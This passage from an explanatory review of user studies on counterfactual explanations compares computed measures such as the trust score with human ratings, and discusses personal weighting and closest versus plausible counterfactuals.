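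All 85 counterfactuals had changed the label, so a hard score would have been 1 for every one and couldn't have explained any difference in how people rated them.

The researchers compared the ratings with seven computed measures:

- the number of changed features
- L1 distance from the original
- distance to the nearest training data
- how unrelated the changed features are to each other, which they call diversity
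- the "oracle score", which multiplies the probabilities that two different models give the target class
- the trust score
- how many of the features that mattered most to the prediction the counterfactual changes

Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with overall quality across the three datasets (r = 0.307), which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in the ratings. All the others had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, including the oracle score, the only one of the seven that uses the model's predicted probability.

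#### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the trust score to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong. It measures whether a classifier agrees with the nearest examples in the data, and it often did this job better than the classifier's own confidence. The version in the user study is

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

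where each distance is an average over the three nearest training examples of that class. If a loan candidate is 0.10 from the nearest approved applicants and 0.15 from the nearest refused ones, its trust score is 1.5. A score below 1 means that the candidate looks more like the people whom the bank refused. Like a probability, it is a graded score that can separate successful candidates, but it depends on real examples as well as the model's label.

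#### Which way the ratings run

It isn't clear whether people preferred counterfactuals with high or low trust scores. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a lower number was better. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale, and their published averages suggest they didn't. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on the original scale. If the scale had been reversed, it would be the worst-rated, and participants would have found most of the explanations hard to understand.

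Their interpretation of the correlations assumes the opposite, that a higher rating is better. For mushrooms, explanations with more changes had lower ratings, which they take to mean that people prefer fewer changes. They may have reversed the ratings for this analysis without reporting it, or misread the direction. Reversing the scale changes the sign of every correlation but not its size, so the figure of 0.307 gives the strength of the relationship but not its direction.

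Diversity correlated negatively with quality in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset. Whichever way the scale runs, people liked diversity in one dataset and disliked it in the other, so no fixed weight for diversity in a sum could match both sets of ratings.

#### Combining the measures

Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven measures. Linear models did worse than guessing the average rating. Random forests were the best of the five types of model, but on average they also did worse than guessing the average. They did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. Some of that 33% is probably luck, because it was the best result from 127 combinations tested on only 25 explanations.

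These results are evidence against using a computed ranking as a substitute for asking people, but they don't prove that the measures are irrelevant. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Participants also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any measure can predict their ratings. One method, prototype-guided search, generated all the counterfactuals, so they probably varied less than the output of several methods would. People might ignore small differences in distance but still object to an explanation that changes every feature.

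### What predicts satisfaction

Human ratings are much easier to predict from other human ratings. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 196 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities.

Together, the seven qualities explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the changes) and trust (whether the changes would bring about the promised outcome). With the other ratings held constant, a one-point increase in either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came next, at 0.17. The other five qualities alone explained 58% of the variation.

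This doesn't contradict Liedeker and colleagues, because the predictors are different. A person who likes an explanation may give it high marks for everything, which makes satisfaction easy to predict from that person's other ratings. Domnich and colleagues also edited some explanations to make their quality vary more. A method that ranks new candidates has no such ratings and must calculate a substitute.

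The prominence of feasibility may help explain why the computed measures had weak results. None of the seven measures in Liedeker and colleagues' study tests whether a person could make the changes, and they suggest actionability as a missing factor. Trust, as Domnich and colleagues use the term, also differs from the trust score, although a counterfactual that resembles real successful cases might be easier to believe.

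Different people may also need different weights. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which participants first chose between pairs of explanations, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to each person. The resulting personal measure predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84% accuracy and matched preferences better than ordinary proximity did.

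In the loan example, personal weights could reverse the order of c1 and c3. c1 needs a rise in income of 33% of the range, while c3 needs a rise of 25% and a cut in debt of 32%. If a change in income counts more than four times as much as an equally large change in debt, c3 is closer. An applicant with savings but no prospect of a raise might well weight the changes this way.

### Closest or plausible

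Ratings measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them understand a model. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested understanding with an online game in which players fed imaginary aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the group of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, the player saw counterfactuals describing what would have worked better.

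Kuhl and colleagues showed one group of players the closest counterfactuals and another group plausible ones, which had to be examples from the tree's training data and were therefore often further from the player's choice. Among the 74 players whose data they kept, the group that saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly more aliens in the last two rounds, with a large difference in the final one. The researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to be more helpful.

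The evidence is limited, because the difference between the groups over the whole game wasn't statistically significant. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals were also no better at naming the plants that mattered. One of the main benefits of a plausible explanation is that it fits what people already know, but nobody knows what aliens plausibly eat, so the game removed that benefit. A loan applicant would notice that a salary of £90,000 is unusual in their first year at work. Players could also change any plant without effort or expense, so the result is better evidence about how people learn a model's behaviour than about how they choose advice to follow.

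Although one group of players performed better, both groups gave similar answers when Kuhl and colleagues asked whether the feedback was helpful and whether they could use it. A ranking based on those answers would have treated the two kinds of counterfactual as equally good.
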